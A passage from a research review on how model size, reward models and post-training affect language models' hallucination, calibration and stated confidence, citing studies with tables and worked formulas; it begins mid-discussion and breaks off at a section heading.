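In one test with no right answers, the researchers took questions whose answers were lists, replaced the subject with a made-up one and asked the models to continue the list. A prompt might begin "The following 25 manga were drawn by Haru Tanemura", an invented artist. Invented items accounted for about 15% of the output from Pythia models with under a billion parameters and over 30% from larger ones. The larger models also repeated themselves less.

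No Pythia model abstained on this test, so the larger ones did not abstain less often than the smaller ones. The hallucination rate counts only distinct false items, because Ivgi and colleagues scored a false item as a hallucination the first time it appeared and as a repetition after that. A model that writes one false title 25 times therefore has a hallucination rate of 4%, while one that writes 25 different false titles has a rate of 100%, though every title in both lists is false. In a list of 25, the reported rise is from about four different false items to about eight.

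Real lists rarely repeat items, so a model that is better at imitating lists will produce more variety whether or not it has learned anything about the subject. More training seems to have the same effect as more parameters. Early in training, the 6.9B Pythia model mostly repeated itself, but later it produced more correct items and more invented ones.

The pattern also held when the researchers did not specify 25 items. Average repetitions fell from 16.4 in smaller Pythia models to 9.7 in larger ones, and inventions rose from 2.9 to 6.2. In biographies of very obscure people, larger models likewise stated more facts and more falsehoods. Ivgi and colleagues acknowledge that Min and colleagues had earlier found larger models within a family to be more precise.

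They also showed the models three short lists that each ended with a change of topic, to let them change topic instead of inventing more items. Pythia models rarely did so. Llama 2 and Llama 3 base models often did, yet the share of invented items still grew with size. This part of the study comes closest to showing a lower threshold, because these models could stop and sometimes did. But it rests on very few sizes per family, and it doesn't measure how likely each model was to be right when it continued the list.

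The change is still a nuisance for users, because they can easily see that a list is repeating itself but have to check to find out that eight manga titles are made up.

### Do errors snowball faster in larger models?

More recently, Chakrabarti (2026) argued in *Reliability Scales Inversely* that larger models begin a long answer more accurately but then get worse faster, because one false statement makes the next more likely. In the study, eleven models from the Qwen3, OLMo 3 and Llama 3 families wrote biographies and other long factual answers, and a version of Claude with web search checked most of the claims.

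Chakrabarti fitted a curve to show how the chance that a claim is false changes with its position in the answer. The main measure is the relative rise in that chance from the start of an answer to the end, which grows up to 39-fold with model size. The table gives the results for Qwen3 biographies. The last two columns use the same curves to give the error rate at the end of an answer and the factor by which the odds of an error grew (the odds are the chance that a claim is false divided by the chance that it is true).

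| Model size | False claims at start | Relative rise | False claims at end | Odds of an error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 97.0% | 1.6% | 98.6% | 2.1 |
| 1.7B | 90.1% | 5.8% | 95.3% | 2.3 |
| 4B | 66.5% | 38.7% | 92.2% | 5.9 |
| 8B | 42.4% | 63.2% | 69.2% | 3.1 |
| 14B | 15.8% | 127.2% | 35.9% | 3.0 |
| 32B | 13.8% | 229.6% | 45.5% | 5.2 |

The relative rise is a poor way to compare these models because it makes accurate ones look unstable. If 97% of a model's claims are false at the start, that rate can rise by at most about 3% of its value, whereas a rate that starts at 14% can rise sevenfold.

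The results differ when measured in odds, which have no such ceiling. The two smallest models deteriorated least, but there was no steady trend from 4B upward, and the 4B model did slightly worse than the 32B one. On a larger set of general questions, the odds of an error grew by a factor of 1.5 at 0.6B, 2.7 at 4B, 2.2 at 14B and 3.1 at 32B. The larger of the two OLMo models deteriorated less than the smaller on biographies but more on the general questions. Even at the end of their answers, the largest Qwen3 models were far more accurate than the smallest.

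Chakrabarti's second measure compares the chance of a false claim after another false claim with the chance after a true one. The ratio rose from 1.08 at 0.6B to 1.71 at 8B, counting only answers that contained both kinds of claim. Both chances fell as the models grew, from 80% to 50% after a false claim and from 74% to 29% after a true one. The odds of a false claim were 1.4 times as high after a false claim as after a true one at 0.6B, 2.3 times at 1.7B and 2.4 times at 8B, so nearly all of the increase came between the two smallest models. Errors might also cluster simply because a model knows some parts of a subject worse than others.

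The paper's best evidence comes from an experiment in which Chakrabarti adjusted a model's token probabilities when they strayed too far from those of a larger model. The adjustment removed the most extreme disagreements while keeping the average disagreement the same, and it cut later false claims by 35% to 74%. This is good reason to think that errors depend on how a model chooses its words as well as on what it has learned. However, the adjustment uses the larger model's probabilities, so it may bring in some of that model's knowledge. The large reduction at every model size also does not show that errors snowball faster in bigger models.

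In all four Qwen3 models tested, from 0.6B to 8B parameters, repeated samples disagreed less about false claims that followed another false claim than about the first false claim in a run. The measured uncertainty was 28% to 34% lower for the later claims. A tool that flags claims on which samples disagree would therefore tend to catch the first error and miss the ones that follow.

### Better calibration at the same stated confidence

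Early evidence in favor of larger models came from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, which found that larger models gave better-calibrated probabilities to answers and were better at assessing what they didn't know. Ivgi and colleagues mention two studies from 2024 that limit this result. Kapoor and colleagues found that it did not hold for some popular open models, and Yona and colleagues found that models struggle to put their uncertainty into words.

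The calibration of a model's stated confidence can improve almost entirely because its accuracy rises. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, asked 11 open models from 0.5B to 14B to give an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100 on questions from ARC-Challenge, a school science test, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions. Accuracy rose with size in every family, and calibration error fell. But the median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both tests.

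The Gemma 3 models are a good example. The last column shows the expected calibration error (ECE) each model would have had if its stated confidence had been 95% on every question.

| Model and test | Accuracy | Measured ECE | ECE if it always said 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, science | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.695 |
| 4B, science | 72.6% | 0.224 | 0.224 |
| 12B, science | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.058 |
| 1B, misconceptions | 23.7% | 0.675 | 0.713 |
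| 4B, misconceptions | 41.2% | 0.541 | 0.538 |
| 12B, misconceptions | 67.1% | 0.262 | 0.279 |

Always stating 95% confidence would produce calibration errors close to those measured. The 12B model looks well calibrated on the science test because its accuracy there happens to be near 95%. It gets fewer answers right on the misconceptions, where its calibration is worse than the 4B model's on science. Its calibration error would probably grow again on still harder questions.

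The Qwen2.5 models' average stated confidence on the science test rose from about 83% at 0.5B to 94% at 14B. These averages are estimated by adding ECE to accuracy, which assumes the models were overconfident at every confidence level. Accuracy rose about five times as much, from 34% to 92%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from about 49 percentage points to 2.

Larger models were better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones in some cases, but not all. The AUROC of Qwen2.5's stated confidence rose with size from 0.52 to 0.66 on the science test and from 0.48 to 0.63 on the misconception questions. For Gemma 3 on science, it was 0.52 at 1B and 0.51 at 12B. Although the 12B model had the best calibration in its family, its confidence barely helped identify which answers were wrong.

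Shen also tested using the stated confidence to decide when a model should hand a question to a person. The method looks for a cut-off that keeps errors among the model's own answers below 20%, with a statistical guarantee based on 200 test questions. It found one for only three of the 22 combinations of model and test. In two of them, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B on science, the model was accurate enough to answer nearly everything, so the cut-off did little. In the third, Qwen2.5 14B handed over 56% of the misconception questions and got 14% of the rest wrong, a modest improvement on the 21.5% it got wrong when it answered them all.

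In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen used, the correct option came first in all 817 questions, so a model that always chose the first option would have scored 100%. Shen shuffled the options before testing. Otherwise, a small model that tended to choose the first option could have looked better than a more capable large model.

### The randomness of generated text

Calibration can also be a property of whole passages. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compared models' log loss with their entropy. A model's *log loss* is the average of $-\log p$ over text that people wrote, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each token. Its *entropy* is the same average over text that the model writes itself. If the two are equal, the model is about as uncertain when writing as its performance at predicting human text warrants.

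They tested 19 base models from 0.4B to 72B, which continued Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs. Entropy was too high and grew as the text went on, because each odd word made the following ones harder to predict. The gap between entropy and log loss changed with the number of parameters $N$ roughly as

$$\text{error}\propto N^{b}$$

with $b$ around −0.05 for prose and −0.3 for code. A model ten times as large would have about half the error on code. On prose its error would fall by only 11%, and halving it would take a model about a million times as large.

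Cao and colleagues explain the difference by how often rare things occur. Suppose that a model goes off track whenever it produces something it saw only once in training. (Kalai and colleagues' estimate for birthdays rests on the same idea.) If the $i$-th most common item has a frequency proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, then after $m$ training examples the chance of producing such an item shrinks as

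$$m^{1/\alpha-1}$$

For prose, $\alpha$ is close to 1, so the exponent is near zero and more data barely helps, because new rare items always appear. For the code in the study, $\alpha$ was 1.5, which gives an exponent of −0.33. The prediction fits well, but the researchers acknowledge that three datasets are a small test.

Unlike overprecise models, these base models had too much entropy, meaning that their text was more random than it should be. Cao and colleagues describe this as underconfidence. Instruction tuning reduced entropy, and the largest tuned models ended up with too little. By this measure, more parameters alone did not make models too sure of themselves. However, entropy over a passage is very different from confidence in a fact, since a model can vary its wording while giving the same wrong date each time.

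Models improve slowly on prose, so it is unsurprising that long answers deteriorate at every model size. This slow improvement also fits the odds in Chakrabarti's data better than the claim that larger models deteriorate ever faster.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things, and the same two models could support both sides. Suppose a small model has accurate token probabilities of 90% for 60 of its answers and 20% for another 40. A larger, more capable model has 80 answers at 90% and 20 at 20%. Both models answer every question, and both give their confidence as 95% when asked.

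| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 62 | 76 |
| Wrong | 38 | 24 |
| Avoided | 0 | 0 |
| ECE of token probabilities | 0 | 0 |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.33 | 0.19 |

The two models differ only in knowledge, but how well calibrated they appear would depend on the measurement. Token probabilities would show both to be perfectly calibrated. Asking for a percentage would show both to be overconfident and suggest that calibration improves with size. Counting refusals would show that neither model ever declines to answer when it lacks the knowledge.

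Shen's results are mostly of this kind. The models had to choose an option, so their answering threshold had no effect, and they stated about the same confidence regardless of their knowledge. In the Pythia results, the failures change from repetitive loops to invented content. Cao and colleagues did not measure the models' knowledge of particular facts or how readily they stated them. Of these findings, the best evidence for a low answering threshold is that the newer models in Zhou and colleagues' study kept answering when the questions became too hard for them.

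However, that finding can't be attributed to size, because OpenAI changed the data and the tuning as well as the number of parameters between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Better-controlled comparisons also have this problem. In both Shen's and Chakrabarti's studies, the Llama "family" combines 1B and 3B models from one release with an 8B model from another. In the entropy study, the exponent for prose was about zero in the older families, Llama 2 and Pythia, and about −0.13 in the newer ones, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, so the benefit of size depended on training. Cao and colleagues suspect that better data late in pre-training made the difference, but of the four families, only Pythia has public training details.

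Unlike the other models, the Pythia models share the same training data across sizes and have no post-training, which makes them the fairest test of size but also the least like a chatbot. None of them abstained on the made-up subjects, so greater size could not have reduced abstention. GPT-4 rarely refuses, more likely because of its tuning than its size. Moros-Daval notes that developers encouraged a "never evasive" stance because they wanted models that rarely turn down a request.

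## What readers and raters reward in an answer

Developers could unintentionally train a chatbot that rarely admits doubt if the people who rate its answers dislike doubt. Human feedback can make a chatbot bolder only if raters prefer a bold answer to a cautious one of the same quality, and if the *reward model*, which is trained to predict their choices, learns that preference. There is good evidence that people dislike refusals and that many automated judges give hedged answers lower scores, but much less evidence that people reward extra confidence.

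### What readers infer from the text

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much readers miss when they see a model's text but not its token probabilities. Their 301 participants read answers with explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions too specialized for most participants to check, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

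One group saw the models' ordinary explanations. Another group saw explanations of three different lengths in which the models had been told to say they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure". The last column of the table shows the results when this wording matched the model's token confidence.

| Model and measure | Model's token confidence | Readers, ordinary explanations | Readers, matched wording |
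|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, ECE | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2, ECE | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o, ECE | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-3.5, AUROC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2, AUROC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o, AUROC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, and they overrated the answers to the multiple-choice questions. Some of that overrating may come from how the researchers chose the questions. To get an even spread of model confidence, they included more hard questions than usual. GPT-4o got 63% of the chosen trivia questions right, compared with 85% of a larger sample, so a reader who expected its usual accuracy would look overconfident. But PaLM 2 did about as well on the chosen questions as on the full set (50% against 51%), and readers of its answers had the highest calibration error.

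Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Every length was paired with every level of stated certainty, so length raised readers' confidence independently of how certain the wording was.

In a simulation by Steyvers and colleagues, matching the wording to the model's confidence closed between a third and two thirds of the gap in discrimination. No reader used such a system; the simulation kept only the ratings where the wording happened to fit the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues also picked the cut-offs for "sure" and "somewhat sure" that worked best on the same data, which overstates the benefit. GPT-3.5's readers still improved when the results were averaged over all the cut-offs tried, reaching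 an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.203 and an AUROC of 0.649.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested hedges in actual use. When the researchers added hedges to exactly the messages the model got wrong, people's acceptance of those messages fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct messages hardly changed. Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty appeared on correct messages about a third of the time and had no significant effect. Readers evidently respond to hedges, but the hedges have to be accurate to help.

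People treat an answer without a hedge as a confident one. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Kaitlyn Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people only the opening words of answers to hard questions about capital cities and asked them to choose between relying on the answer and looking it up. They relied on emphatic openings such as "I'm certain it's" nearly 90% of the time, and on plain ones just as often, but on hedged ones only about 10% of the time.

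### Advice that makes people surer

Model answers also affect how confident people are in their own answers. In an experiment in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025), people first answered yes-or-no reasoning questions alone. They got 66% right but estimated 70%, overconfident by about 4 points. They then saw a model's answer and could revise their own.

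The model's advice raised people's accuracy by 5.6 to 7 points, but it raised their confidence more. Overconfidence grew by 4.2 points when people saw only the model's answer, and by 7.6 points when they also saw its stated confidence. Showing the model's confidence did not significantly improve accuracy. The whole effect came from people who had been relatively unsure at the start.

This result can be reconciled with the benefit of matched wording because the two experiments used different signals. Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording to token probabilities, which separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. Sun and colleagues showed people the models' own stated confidence, which was far too high. Passing on a model's confidence helps readers only if that confidence is reliable.

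Wrong advice from a language model can make people much less likely to answer "I don't know." Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform. They chose details that their model almost always got wrong. In the first of five experiments, people answered "I don't know" to 36% of the questions without access to the model and to 6% with it. In another, access raised average confidence from 30 to 76 and lowered the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%.

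Paying people for accuracy helped a little. In a third experiment, some people gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, with a reminder before every question. They said "I don't know" 41% of the time without the model and 8% with it. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that AI may alter the threshold at which people decide they know enough to answer, but their confidence data allow a simpler explanation. People paid this way should answer whenever they are more than 50% sure, and in the experiment that measured confidence under the same payments, those with access to the model reported an average confidence of 74. They could have kept the same threshold and still answered almost everything, because the advice had made them too sure.

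The researchers built these questions to defeat the model, so the results don't tell us how much harm advice does in ordinary use.

### A wrong answer or no answer

Raters in preference training report whether they like an answer, which is different from whether they believe it. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people each rate 18 responses on a five-point scale. Up to four were refusals, and the rest were split evenly between right and wrong answers. The table's figures for right and wrong answers are estimates from the reported averages and differences.

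| Response | Satisfaction | Perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | about 3.8 | about 3.9 |
| Wrong answer | about 3.0 | about 3.1 |
| Refusal with a reason (2 of 18 responses) | 1.9 | – |
| Refusal without a reason | 1.2 | – |

Using these satisfaction ratings as a reward would encourage guessing even more than accuracy grading does, where a wrong answer scores no better than abstaining. A plausible wrong answer would score 1.8 points higher than an unexplained refusal, so a model trying to maximize its reward should always answer.

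Nahar and colleagues stress that people preferred wrong answers to refusals even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones. But the participants didn't know which answers were wrong, and on average they rated these slightly above the middle of the accuracy scale. Many were probably satisfied with a wrong answer because they believed it, so the experiment doesn't show that people knowingly prefer a falsehood to a refusal.

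Refusals did not significantly lower people's overall rating of the system. In training, raters who compare single responses would mark down each refusal even if occasional refusals didn't lower users' opinion of the chatbot as a whole. People also rated the system's other answers no more accurate than those of a system that never refused.

### The same answer with and without a hedge

Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues looked for a bias against hedging in four datasets used to train a reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. They also chose plain texts 9% more often than emphatic ones, so they did not favor confident wording for its own sake.

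These differences are small and have another possible cause. If the writers hedged when they were unsure, the hedged answers were probably wrong more often, and raters may have rejected them for that reason. A fair test would have raters compare the same answer with and without the hedge.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports a test in which nine people marked plain and hedged answers as right or wrong. Their accuracy was 87.3% for plain answers and 87.0% for hedged ones, so hedging made almost no difference. But they could see the correct answers and were judging only correctness, not choosing which answer they preferred.

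Language models, which developers often use as cheaper graders, did worse on the same task. GPT-4o marked 93% of correct answers as correct, but only 74% when a hedge was added. For Llama 3 8B, the share fell from 95% to 48%. GPT-4 Turbo was an exception and accepted slightly more answers when they were hedged.

Raters seem to penalize hedges much less when they have an answer key. With a key, Llama 3 70B accepted 92% of the hedged correct answers, down from 95%. In another test, the same model had no key and chose between responses from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5. It preferred GPT-4o's responses 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to them. Human raters without a key might also be less fair to hedges than the nine people were.

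A later test suggests the problem also affects larger and newer models. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), seven language models graded hedged and confident answers to job interview questions. All seven gave the hedged answers lower scores, and the gap was widest for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of the Llama models tested (2.44 for hedged answers and 3.74 for confident ones).

### What reward models prefer

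Reward models can penalize hedges much more heavily than the raters did. Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues tested one trained on the four datasets by having it score replies to questions about capital cities. Plain replies averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The order resembles the raters' preferences, but the gaps between the scores look out of proportion to the small differences in the data.

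Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favor responses that state high confidence. They took pairs of better and worse responses from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and added a confidence score to each response, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). They then compared versions of the same response that differed only in this score. ArmoRM, a reward model, and Tulu 2, a chatbot whose preference training lets it also serve as one, consistently favored the version with the higher score, whether the response was the better or the worse of its pair.

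This is the clearest evidence that stated confidence can earn a reward by itself. The reward models probably didn't learn this directly from human raters, though. Leng and colleagues note that the data used to train reward models generally lack explicit confidence scores, so raters had few chances to express a preference about them. The models must have generalized from something else, perhaps raters' dislike of hedges or ordinary text in which low scores accompany poor work.

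The bias also varies between reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) labeled answers as having low, medium or high confidence and tested whether reward models preferred higher confidence when the answer was correct. Two models built on Llama 8B did so to a fair degree, but one built on DeBERTa, the older type of model that Kaitlyn Zhou's team had tested, did not. Developers can also correct the bias. Leng and colleagues trained a reward model to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. It then favored low confidence on the bad responses and could still tell good responses from bad ones about as well as before.

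### Confidence, length or detail

Raters may reward long answers because they seem thorough, so developers sometimes subtract points for length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that this penalty can backfire, because a model can shorten its answers by dropping hedges. Removing a preference for length could therefore make answers sound surer, though the paper did not directly test whether reward models rely more on stated confidence once length is penalized.

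There is human evidence that people dislike hedges and refusals and tend to believe longer explanations, but not that they prefer emphatic claims. Training on these preferences should therefore produce plain, unhedged answers more than explicit claims of certainty, though readers take both as equally confident.

None of these experiments varied how precise a model's answer was, for example by comparing "1931" with "the 1930s". The best evidence that people prefer more precise answers is still the older work on human estimates, such as the question about the number of UN members. Chatbot raters plausibly share this preference, but the case that feedback makes models answer at lower confidence by penalizing refusals is stronger than the case that it makes their answers more precise.

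### When readers learn that an answer was wrong

People in the UN experiment preferred the narrow range even though they knew it missed the true number, so people can still prefer a precise answer after learning that it's wrong, at least when the error is small. Mistakes affect trust in a chatbot more, if people find out about them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who received feedback after each conversation came to rely more on helpful assistants and less on unhelpful ones. Without feedback, their reliance didn't change over repeated conversations, and the assistants were as persuasive when arguing for false claims as for true ones.

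Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues also gave people feedback in a 50-question game. Players earned a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking the answer up. In one version, people relied on 81% of the emphatic answers to the first 20 questions, although five of those answers were wrong and only 66% were correct.

The paper calls this overreliance, but under its scoring rule anyone without other information should rely on every answer that is 66% likely to be right. Over the last 30 questions, the emphatic answers were always right and the hedged ones always wrong, yet players who had seen confident errors made the best choice only 86% of the time. Players who had instead seen five correct answers with needless hedges did so 98% of the time. People who discover a chatbot's confident errors therefore trust it somewhat less, even after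 it stops making them.

Raters who can't check an answer don't penalize it for being wrong. Giving them the correct answers would probably help, because the nine people who had the correct answers ignored hedges. But if raters then marked only whether an answer was right, models would again have an incentive to guess, as they do on accuracy benchmarks.

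## Models before and after post-training

If raters and reward models give lower scores to hedged answers and refusals, training on their judgments should make a model sound more confident. The fairest test is to compare one model before and after that training, because two separately built models also differ in knowledge.

### GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison. It tested GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and recorded the probability the model gave each option's letter. Before post-training, these probabilities closely matched how often the options were right, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007. After post-training, the ECE was 0.074. But post-training hardly changed what the model could answer, as the base model averaged 73.7% on a set of exams and the post-trained model 74.0%.

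An error of 0.074 looks small partly because OpenAI counted all four options, not just the one the model preferred. Suppose a model is 90% sure of its preferred option but right 80% of the time, so its confidence in that option is 10 points too high. If it spreads the other 10% evenly, each remaining option gets 3.3% but is right 6.7% of the time, a gap of 3.3 points. The average gap over the four options is 5 points, half the gap on the preferred option. If GPT-4's errors followed this pattern, its confidence in its preferred answers was about 15 points too high.

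The plots show only the calibration of token probabilities, which users never see, on one multiple-choice test. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that the probabilities GPT-4 stated in words were substantially better calibrated than its token probabilities, even after rescaling. OpenAI kept its training method secret, so outsiders can't tell whether instruction tuning or RLHF worsened calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that later developers have mostly not repeated the before-and-after comparison.

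### Six newer pairs

Researchers can repeat this comparison when a developer releases both versions of a model. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) does so for six pairs, also using token probabilities on MMLU. The arrows run from the base model to the post-trained model in its usual chat format.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
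|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% → 69% | 0.07 → 0.17 | 0.17 → 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% → 79% | 0.06 → 0.11 | 0.12 → 0.14 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% → 73% | 0.04 → 0.24 | 0.17 → 0.25 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% → 83% | 0.04 → 0.14 | 0.11 → 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% → 58% | 0.06 → 0.42 | 0.20 → 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% → 74% | 0.10 → 0.25 | 0.14 → 0.24 |

All six models answered more questions correctly after post-training, but their Brier scores all got worse. The Brier score depends on both knowledge and calibration, so the added overconfidence worsened the scores more than the added accuracy improved them. Rescaling the probabilities might reverse much of this decline, as it did for GPT-4o.

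The tuned Gemma 3 4B got 42% of the questions wrong and had an ECE of 0.42, so it must have been almost certain of nearly every answer. (The paper describes an average over all four options, but on that count a model that was always certain and wrong 42% of the time would score only 0.21. The figures therefore seem to cover the chosen answer alone.)

The chat format might have caused the tuned models' worse calibration, since they often open with "Sure" or "Certainly" instead of a letter. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore also ran the tuned models with the plain prompt they had used for the base models. On average, tuning alone added 0.13 to the ECE, and the chat format added another 0.03.

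Asking for a percentage did not fix the tuned models' calibration, despite the earlier result for GPT-4. Each model rated all four options separately, and in every pair the tuned model's stated percentages had a higher ECE than the base model's. The ECE ranged from 0.17 to 0.52 for the base models and from 0.41 to 0.71 for the tuned ones.

### Why a base model's answers should be calibrated

A base model is trained to predict the next token, so it is easy to see why it might give well-calibrated probabilities to single letters. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that the same should hold for the meaning of a whole answer, which is less obvious, and they tested the idea in more than 650 experiments.

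They asked each question 50 times and grouped the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. The model's confidence is the share of answers in the largest group. The model is *semantically calibrated* if, among questions where 70% of its answers agree, the most common answer is right 70% of the time.

The argument starts from the log loss that pre-training minimizes. Suppose that on some type of question a model gives its leading answer 70% of the time, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. With one alternative answer, its average loss is

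$$-0.6\ln 0.7-0.4\ln 0.3\approx 0.696$$

If it gave the leading answer 60% of the time instead, the loss would be

$$-0.6\ln 0.6-0.4\ln 0.4\approx 0.673$$

A miscalibrated model can therefore always improve its predictions by shifting some probability towards or away from its leading answer. Nakkiran and colleagues also prove the converse, so a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such shift would help. They then assume, much as Kalai and colleagues do, that long pre-training leaves no easy improvements to make. They have proved this only partly and rely on experiments for the rest.

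The improvement is easy only if the model can predict, before it starts generating an answer, how often it would end up answering "Paris". It doesn't have to predict whether "Paris" is correct. A model generates one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely it has to adjust its probabilities from the first token. The researchers tested this condition by training a small add-on to predict a model's distribution of answers from the question alone. Where the add-on did well, the model was usually well calibrated.

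Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated on both trivia and mathematics, including those with under a billion parameters (the range was 0.5 to 72 billion). More accurate models had neither higher nor lower calibration error. Accuracy is only a stand-in for scale here, since most developers don't disclose how much data and computing power they used. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that calibration improved with size and further pre-training. The two results differ on whether scale improves calibration, but more capable base models were not more overconfident in either.

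### Where the calibration breaks

Rewards for correct answers give a model a different incentive. Take the same type of question, where the leading answer is right 60% of the time and the alternative 40%. A calibrated model that gives the two answers in those proportions will be right

$$0.6^2+0.4^2=52\%$$

of the time. If it always gave the leading answer, it would be right 60% of the time and earn more reward. But then all 50 of its answers would agree, so its measured confidence would be 100% and its accuracy 60%. This model has learned nothing and still prefers the same answer. It has only stopped showing that it was unsure.

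Supervised instruction tuning uses the same loss as pre-training, so the theory gives no reason to expect it to cause miscalibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with supervised tuning, and one trained further with *direct preference optimization*, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The version trained with direct preference optimization was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

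*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* reached nearly the opposite conclusion: instruction tuning significantly damaged calibration, and RLHF afterwards did little further damage. The training data may explain the difference. The damage was worse with artificial examples that were unlike natural text, and it grew as tuning went on. Nakkiran's theory predicts calibration only on questions that resemble the training data, and a model that sees the same narrow set of examples several times may lose it. There was also less calibration left to lose by the time RLHF began, because the model was already miscalibrated. Supervised tuning therefore seems able to harm calibration, though the damage isn't inevitable.

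*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) also points to overfitting. It compared Llama 2 before and after RLHF and found that the base model was well calibrated on each wording of a question, so averaging over several paraphrases helped it little. The paper suggests that post-training may tie a model's answers too closely to a question's wording.

Written-out reasoning breaks calibration in another way. In a hard calculation, a model can't predict its final answer before doing the work, so the condition for semantic calibration fails. Base models that reasoned through mathematics problems were underconfident. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was nearly always right, but many of their attempts gave a different answer. Tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on grade-school problems, but they were overconfident on competition problems. People show a similar pattern on easy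 and hard quizzes.

Reasoning can also improve calibration. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) told a tuned 8B Llama model to think step by step. Its calibration error fell from 0.271 to 0.212 on a measure that gives extra weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. That test used short factual questions, whereas the failures in Nakkiran's experiments were in mathematics.

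### Preference training and stated confidence

Leng and colleagues showed that some reward models favor high confidence scores, and they also measured a model's stated confidence before and after reinforcement learning on such rewards. Each arrow in the table goes from Llama 3 8B with only supervised tuning to the same model after reinforcement learning. The last column is an estimate of average stated confidence, calculated as accuracy plus ECE, as for Shen's models.

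| Test | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Estimated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, direct answer | 12% → 11% | 0.861 → 0.884 | 0.52 → 0.50 | 98.3% → 99.4% |
| Science, direct answer | 87% → 91% | 0.093 → 0.068 | 0.61 → 0.65 | 96.6% → 97.9% |
| Common sense, direct answer | 72% → 76% | 0.208 → 0.173 | 0.59 → 0.58 | 92.6% → 93.7% |
| Mathematics, with reasoning | 55% → 74% | 0.437 → 0.257 | 0.51 → 0.52 | 98.5% → 99.6% |
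| Science, with reasoning | 86% → 88% | 0.094 → 0.086 | 0.65 → 0.68 | 95.0% → 96.5% |
| Common sense, with reasoning | 71% → 74% | 0.193 → 0.177 | 0.62 → 0.63 | 90.3% → 91.3% |

The estimated confidence rose in all six tests, as expected from a reward that favors confidence, but only by 1 to 1.5 points. It was already near its maximum after supervised tuning, so it had little room to rise. Accuracy rose more than confidence in five of the six tests, and calibration error fell in those five. Discrimination was poor before the reinforcement learning and changed little.

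Matta and colleagues found a larger trade-off when they compared Llama 3.1 70B with Nemotron, a version that Nvidia trained further with RLHF. They measured confidence by the agreement among 16 answers. The calibration error fell slightly, from 0.365 to 0.325, but the AUROC fell from 0.591 to 0.498, which is no better than chance.

This is weak evidence, though. If a model got 50 of the test's 200 questions right, a signal with no information could easily score from 0.41 to 0.59 by luck, so even the starting value of 0.591 is barely distinguishable from chance. The starting model also appears to have been tuned already, because the paper's appendix lists the same two figures for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.3 70B. At most, the comparison shows the effect of extra RLHF on an already tuned model.

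### Confidence in one's own answers

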